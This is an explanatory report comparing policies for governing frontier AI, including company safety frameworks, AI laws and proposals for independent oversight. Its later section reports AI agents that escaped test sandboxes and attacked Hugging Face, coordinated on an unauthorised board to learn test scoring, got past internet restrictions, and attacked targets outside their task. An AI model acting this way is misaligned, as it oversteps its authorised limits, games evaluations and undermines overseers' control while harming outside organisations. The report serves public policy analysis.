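# Policies for frontier AI: deployment with safeguards, prohibition until safety is shown, independent standard-setters and bans on particular uses

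## What do the rival policies say, and where do they disagree?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the models in training that will replace them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, so the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about virology. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems when the report came out in February 2026, and most efforts to manage the risks were voluntary. Governments, developers and campaigners disagree about what should replace or reinforce those efforts. Some would let development continue under safeguards, while others would prohibit it until independent evidence shows that it is safe. Two further proposals are to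 have independent bodies set safety standards instead of developers, and to ban particular uses.

Each of these rules has to apply at some stage of a model's life. In training, the first stage, a developer runs a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, then refines the result for particular tasks and behaviour. Internal use follows, when the company's own staff use the model, often for code and research for its successor. Public release, through an app, a paid interface or a download, usually comes last. A law that covers only release lets a company keep a dangerous model and use it internally, where thieves could steal it and engineers could use it to build something stronger. Recent proposals therefore cover earlier stages too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law in November 2026 that would require developers to assess risks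 each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### The four policies

Under deployment with safeguards, developers keep building and releasing AI systems but tighten safeguards as capabilities or risks grow. Safeguards limit what a system does or who can use it, and include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring users, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. Supporters think the danger depends largely on how carefully people build and govern the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a middle way, reasoning that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dismisses a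 pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues instead for pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Prohibition pending evidence bans a class of AI systems until developers meet a stated standard of evidence that the systems are safe. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argued for this in a podcast debate in late 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He said that companies must satisfy independent scientists that medicines, cars and aircraft are safe enough before selling them, and that AI developers should have to do the same. He favours some uses of AI, and praised self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Supporters of prohibition disagree about how much to ban. The institute's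 statement of October 2025 covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced after a series of safeguard failures in 2026 would also pause other advanced AI development, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

Separation is the rule that those who build frontier AI do not write the safety standards or judge whether they have met them. Even an honest company that has spent billions on a model and fears a rival's launch has a reason to read a borderline result favourably, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. Wheeler (2026) states the premise in the title of *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Few people in this debate defend self-regulation on its own. Even Amodei writes that nobody should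 trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, a line that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The dispute is about how much of the standard-setting and judging should be done outside the company.

A domain ban prohibits a particular use of AI regardless of technical safeguards, because the objection is to the use itself. Someone who believes that no machine should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon will still object if the machine becomes more accurate, and a more reliable image generator would not satisfy someone who wants to outlaw non-consensual sexual images of real people. Supporters also like that such a ban is narrow and leaves the same system available for all other uses.

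### Why the policies can be combined

Supporters of these policies often talk past one another because they are answering different questions. Deployment with safeguards and prohibition until safety is shown are rival default rules, which determine whether the law permits or forbids an activity when the evidence is inconclusive. Proposals for independent standard-setters concern who decides. Bans on particular uses concern scope, that is, whether a rule covers a whole system or one use of it.

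The choice of default matters mainly because tests rarely show clearly whether a model is safe. Both camps would release a model that everyone knew to be safe, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

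Evidence can move people from their default position. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposed Tegmark in the debate, fought a California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 because he doubted that larger models of the existing kind would help anyone make a biological weapon. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and performed much better in biology and cybersecurity. Ball decided that the dangers in these two areas now justified targeted regulation, and a year later he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He still put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, and he still opposed a ban on superintelligence.

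The questions are separate, so a legislature can answer each as it likes. Tegmark's proposal combines prohibition with separation, keeping the system off the market until experts with no financial stake decide that the developer has shown enough. Under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes it, developers could advance freely up to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers a stricter rule, and could pass it only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The default therefore changes from permission to prohibition at the threshold. OpenAI offered these as principles for shared industry standards, so the proposal deals much more with the default than with taking the decision away from developers. A legislature could add a domain ban to either package.

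### Five jobs that the debate runs together

"Independent oversight" can mean several things, because governing a frontier model involves five jobs: building the system, writing the standard, testing the system against it, deciding whether the system may proceed, and enforcing that decision. The table shows who would do each job under a company's own safety policy alone, under the law Amodei proposes (as Diario TI summarises it), and under the medicine approval process as Tegmark described it in the debate.

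| Job | Company policy alone | Amodei's proposed law | Medicines, in Tegmark's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Developer | Developer | Company |
| Writing the standard | Developer | Legislators, with a qualified agency setting capability thresholds | Society, through law, by naming the harms it will not accept |
| Testing | Developer, often with invited outsiders | Government agencies or licensed third parties, alongside the developer's own risk assessments | Company, through clinical trials |
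| Deciding | Developer | Regulators may block training, internal use or release | Independent experts |
| Enforcing | Developer | The state, through mandatory rules | The state |

In the medicines column, the drug company runs its own trial and somebody else judges the results, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks independent testing matters most. Conversely, an outside tester who can only report back to the developer changes what people know about a model but not what happens to it. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Amodei's plan. He supports independent audits of risk reports, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough. He doubts that testing has any force until those questions are answered.

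How a regulator's power is worded matters as much as who holds it. If the regulator can block only models that pose an unacceptable risk, it must find the risk first, so the developer can go ahead when the results are ambiguous. If the developer needs the regulator's approval, the regulator can withhold it until the results are clear. Most of Amodei's plan seems to work in the first way, but his capability thresholds are closer to the second, since regulators would hold back a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety.

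### Two older principles and two kinds of error

The argument about defaults is older than AI. In 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* to a precautionary approach, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further in a text reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. The Rio wording permits early action without requiring a ban, whereas the Wingspread wording supplies most of the reasoning behind prohibition until safety is shown.

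The opposing principle is permissionless innovation. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defines it as the notion that experimentation with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. The burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Thierer's later essay, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), adds that the principle's defenders rarely want to abolish existing laws or agencies and mostly mean "don't rush to regulate".

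Each side tends to describe the other at its most extreme. Thierer describes precaution as a demand that developers prove their inventions will cause no harm of any kind, which is far more than the Rio text requires. Deployment with safeguards is stricter than permissionless innovation, because it requires developers to act on risks that are not yet proven.

Any rule can go wrong by permitting something dangerous or by forbidding something safe. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and a test flags 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 safe ones. A law that forbids every flagged model would block 19 safe models and permit 1 dangerous one. If the law instead treated a flag as inconclusive and permitted everything, it would block no safe models but permit all 5 dangerous ones. Changing the default reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test can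 reduce both.

The errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Thierer points to the early internet, where rules barred commercial use until 1989. Nobody could see which services the restriction was preventing until it ended, because those services did not yet exist. In The Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark worries about the opposite error. Societies learned to regulate cars from their crashes, but he places superintelligence with hydrogen bombs, among the technologies where one mistake is too many. Much of the disagreement about defaults depends on a separate question, which is which error is larger.

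### One invented model under each policy

Suppose a developer has trained a model, Larch, and wants to sell access to it and use it to develop its successor. Larch is excellent at coding and biology. One team of testers finds that volunteers with no biological training plan a dangerous laboratory procedure slightly better with Larch than with a search engine, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Another team finds no difference, but then reads in Larch's written reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. Larch refuses nearly all of the testers' harmful requests but complies with a few.

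Under deployment with safeguards, Larch goes on sale. The developer adds filters for biological questions, vets customers who need the model's full abilities, watches for misuse and keeps testing. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies did much the same in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under Amodei's version, a regulator could still intervene. If Larch were much more capable than its predecessors, the developer would also have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work.

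The effect of prohibition pending evidence depends on which systems the law covers. If it covers only superintelligence, the developer may sell Larch, because Larch is strong in two fields and not in nearly all of them. Tegmark's broader version would apply safety standards to any system that credible experts think could cause harm. Larch would then stay off the market until the developer returned with better evidence, because an inconclusive trial does not meet the standard. Larch could meanwhile write code for its successor only if the law did not cover internal use.

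Separation requires people outside the company to decide how large a gap counts as meaningful help, preferably before the trials, and to judge both sets of results against that figure. The developer could still run the trials and submit the data. This doesn't settle what happens to Larch, because an independent body, like a company, needs a default rule for ambiguous results. It also needs a test that works. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that regulators have one. According to Common Dreams, they think nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

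A domain ban applies regardless of Larch's test scores, and even a further trial that cleared the model completely would not lift it. If the law forbids anyone to use AI to make a virus more transmissible, no customer may use Larch for that purpose, including a vaccine laboratory with good intentions and excellent security. The ban does not affect whether the developer may sell Larch to software firms or hospitals.

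## How does continued deployment with safeguards work?

Companies that follow this policy mostly write their own rules, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The details vary a lot, but the frameworks usually require a developer to have certain safeguards in place before going further with a model that has a particular dangerous capability.

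### The steps, followed through one model

In 2026, for example, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to get the company's highest rating for cyber capability, so OpenAI had to apply rules it had only outlined.

The developer first names a threat. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and can describe a plausible route from it to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In cybersecurity, one of the worst cases is a lone attacker using a model to break into military or industrial systems.

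Each area then has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, that means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

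Testing involves a lot of judgement. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy regulators, therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. The evidence on Astra built up over several weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it was.

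Anthropic had run into the same difficulty with a different threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed this threshold. But it was finding this increasingly hard to rule out, and the assessments were more subjective than it liked. For these reasons, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

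The developer then applies the safeguards that match the threshold. At High, OpenAI requires security against theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, protection against misuse before release. Before large-scale use inside the company, a High cyber model also needs protection against misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The 2025 framework does not list safeguards for Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore decides when its own halt ends. By the time it announced Astra's rating, it was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards.

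Safeguards usually come in layers. Anthropic outlined four in 2024: limits on who gets access, classifiers that scan questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines the answers in more depth, and rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards.

Release happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. During research, models run in sealed computing environments called sandboxes, without live internet access. Monitoring continues after research, and OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Monitoring works best when the model writes out its reasoning honestly, because a monitor can then catch a plan to cheat.

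Finally, the developer revises the rules. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

Even when a model clearly crosses a threshold, people can disagree about what the developer must do next. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts claimed that the company had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown, according to Fortune (2026). The framework partly supports both readings. Its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards next to it does not include that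 condition.

### How three frameworks compare

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, group Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* with OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) because in all three, reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls. The table compares the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
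|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
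| If safeguards fall short | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at High; development halts at Critical | No general release until those bodies accept the case for safety |

In every column, the people who decide work for the company. The biggest difference is in cybersecurity, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect cyber operations to cause a catastrophe. Six months after Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating in that area. A model with Astra's hacking skills could therefore trigger a halt under OpenAI's framework without crossing a cyber threshold under Anthropic's, although Anthropic's other policies might still restrict it.

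### What Anthropic changed about its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is described in its own text as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards became inadequate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that company policies share.

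The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar exception. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk does not rise.

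In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise and divided its policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but this is now a recommendation. The revision came two weeks after the sabotage report and also replaced the threshold that had been hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 with a more demanding one.

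Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to what the policy calls highly capable models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could help with biological weapons long before it reached that level, and Anthropic would not have promised to delay it, though the company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

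The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive pause. They were critical of the change at first but came to prefer an honest account of the limits to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep.

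I think

 we would stop is a weaker promise than we will stop, though, and the change has a cost. A company that halts work on a valuable product gives the public and legislators strong evidence that it takes the danger seriously. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead, which explains its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund value these reports, partly because they cover some models that only staff can use, but they expect a report of unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would.

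### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so many of the commitments missing from one company's framework already appear in a competitor's.

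All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a probability or a measurable amount of harm. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause.

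These percentages measure written commitments, not how safe the companies are, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The benchmark builds on an earlier proposal by one of the researchers, and it holds a young industry to practices that other industries developed over decades. The assessment also came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The assessment's most useful finding is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

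### What the law adds

Three laws make parts of this system compulsory. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Developers do not need the EU's approval before release, but under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can demand that they restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

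California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and send it their assessments of catastrophic risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The law gives no agency the power to block a model because the developer's framework is too weak.

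The promises that California enforces may also differ from the better-known ones. OpenAI's SB 53 framework is its Frontier Governance Framework. Its Preparedness Framework is a separate document that may go further than the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Either company could weaken its better-known policy without necessarily changing its obligations under SB 53.

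New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the Act lets a developer release a model without first getting a regulator's permission.

### The argument for learning through deployment

The case for this policy rests on four premises: real use reveals faults that tests miss, people get the benefits sooner, capable models help defenders, and developers can correct errors after release. If all four hold, society should learn more from releasing models under safeguards than from waiting, with an acceptable level of harm.

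The premise about faults has good support. A company can hire only so many testers, while millions of people use a popular model and ask for things that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues report that models also increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. But a developer learns from deployment mainly by seeing things go wrong, which is tolerable when the result is a wrong answer or a minor jailbreak but much less so when it is an engineered pandemic. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks but accepts that new risks may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. Stelling and colleagues, like Tegmark, doubt that society can rely on learning from accidents when the first one could be global or irreversible. A developer could learn some of the same lessons from a limited release, which would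 expose fewer people.

Earlier access to benefits matters most to people with urgent needs, such as patients waiting for a treatment. One objection is that many of the benefits do not depend on the newest model. Toh and Jain argue that students and members of the public who want to learn about AI can do so with a small model that is much harder to misuse. If weaker systems stay available, holding back a frontier model means losing only the extra benefit it would have brought. That extra benefit could still be large in medical research, where a small gain in ability might make a difficult project possible.

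Capable models can help defenders, since the skill that finds a software flaw for an attacker also finds it for the software's owner. Staged release can give the owner a head start, and Anthropic already lets some trusted users work without its usual filters. But after finding a flaw, someone must write a fix and persuade every hospital and factory that uses the software to install it, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. The argument that capable models help defenders is weaker still in biology. Human immune systems can't be updated like software, and OpenAI's framework notes that society has few safeguards against a novel pathogen of the most dangerous class. An advantage for defenders in cybersecurity would therefore not justify releasing a model that is equally good at designing biological viruses.

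Developers can correct many errors in a model that runs on their own computers. They can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers, add filters or withdraw the model. But these measures cannot reverse harm that has already happened. If a customer has used the model to make a pathogen, closing the account will not contain the outbreak. Sabotage inside the company could be just as permanent, because a model that secretly corrupted its successor's training would have done the damage before release.

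Developers also cannot correct a model once anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They cannot monitor or patch a copy on somebody else's computer, and a recall order from the European Commission would not delete it. Safety tests of the original model also reveal little about altered versions. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They also acknowledge that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and depend less on a few large companies. For weak models, those advantages may well outweigh the danger. But for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the argument that developers can correct problems after release fails.

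Theft of the weights has much the same effect, even if the developer never meant to release them. The case for correcting errors after release therefore depends on security as well as on filters and monitoring. That security includes protection against theft by states, which Anthropic now recommends to the industry but no longer promises to provide on its own.

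## Have the safeguards held, and what brakes do developers now propose?

Most of the safeguards in company frameworks protect the public from a finished model. The worst failures of 2026 happened earlier, while developers were training and testing models. Filters on customers' questions could not have prevented these failures, because no customers were involved. Developers responded by halting some of their work, and by the end of November several of their leaders were calling for binding limits on the whole industry.

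### What went wrong

The most serious case involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, inside sandboxes that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

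*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame OpenAI's staff for using weak controls and for leaving the agents unmonitored, with all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying. They write that better sandboxes might have contained this experiment, but that every sandbox has weaknesses a more capable model might find.

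Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. MacCarthy and Beier say the agents reached Australian government websites too, and call these events cyberattacks. The Associated Press wrote that the agents had "probed" the American sites. These accounts don't make clear how much damage the agents did.

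Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, Reuters reported.

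The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looked for the same behaviour in simulation. It gave tasks to a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, by compromising software they relied on. That is more than four times the 6.3% rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Customers use the model with filters on, so these figures are weak evidence about what they would encounter, but better evidence about the model's own tendencies.

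There may be many smaller cases. MacCarthy and Beier cite an Axios report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how trivial some of those incidents were.

Testing for dangerous abilities itself creates some of this danger. To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to let it hack something, often with its filters off. Developers need the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. A law that applies only at release comes too late to govern these tests, so MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct research as well as what they sell.

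### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after the summer's incidents. Anthropic had already held back its model Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking for general release.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
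| By 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No fixed term |
| Late September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out by mid-November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
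| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can flag misuse better |

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, five weeks after the attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models being prepared for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical rating in cybersecurity.

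The escapes continued after the pause. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead attributed this pause to the agents' visits to government websites.

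A few days later OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *AI #195*.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and began to require tightly restricted computing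 clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

### Failed safeguards or working brakes?

Supporters of deployment with safeguards can claim that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's pre-release testing found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company did not sell the model. Both companies published embarrassing reports and gave up time in a close race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) records that Amodei called the six weeks his company gave up "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks that today's mistakes are useful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his September description of current models as a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what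 can go wrong.

Supporters of prohibition reply that developers applied the brakes only after outsiders had been attacked, and that OpenAI's agents escaped again a month after the first pause. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt like more than half way to a full AI takeover, and that she was not sure people would get another warning as clear before it was too late. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe nobody can safely release the companies' most powerful internal models any longer, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of that reporting. On the day of his November essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of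 computing, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

Each side has a case because some safeguards worked and others failed. OpenAI's tests before release caught a model that exceeded its instructions. Its containment failed in July and again in September, and its monitoring was poor in July, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. This record gives some support to a policy that relies mostly on checks before release, but very little to one that assumes developers can safely keep a dangerous model in-house.

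The record also depends heavily on what the companies report about themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to investors, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The critic accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right to me

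, but it settles only whether there was a delay, and leaves open how much the delay cost Anthropic or improved its safety.

A brake on one company doesn't slow the others. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. MacCarthy and Beier compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be safer if all of them slowed down but fears a permanent loss if it slows down alone. This is the main reason developers who have already applied their own brakes say they want a law.

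### How Amodei's proposals changed

In early June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors. Clark told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and compared the cooperation it needed to the steps rival states took to stabilise the nuclear arms race (Isidore 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the warning "cost-free" rhetoric about an option that Anthropic did not plan to take (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). The November delay counts against his claim, though it was only six weeks long.

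Amodei's own essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for something closer to aircraft certification. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, because it was unclear which risks would appear and how to test for them. Amodei argued that Mythos had ended that uncertainty in cybersecurity, and that biology might be next. He proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

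Anthropic's accompanying framework was meant for the very few companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack under these rules, but the power to block a release could not have prevented it, because the attack happened during a test.

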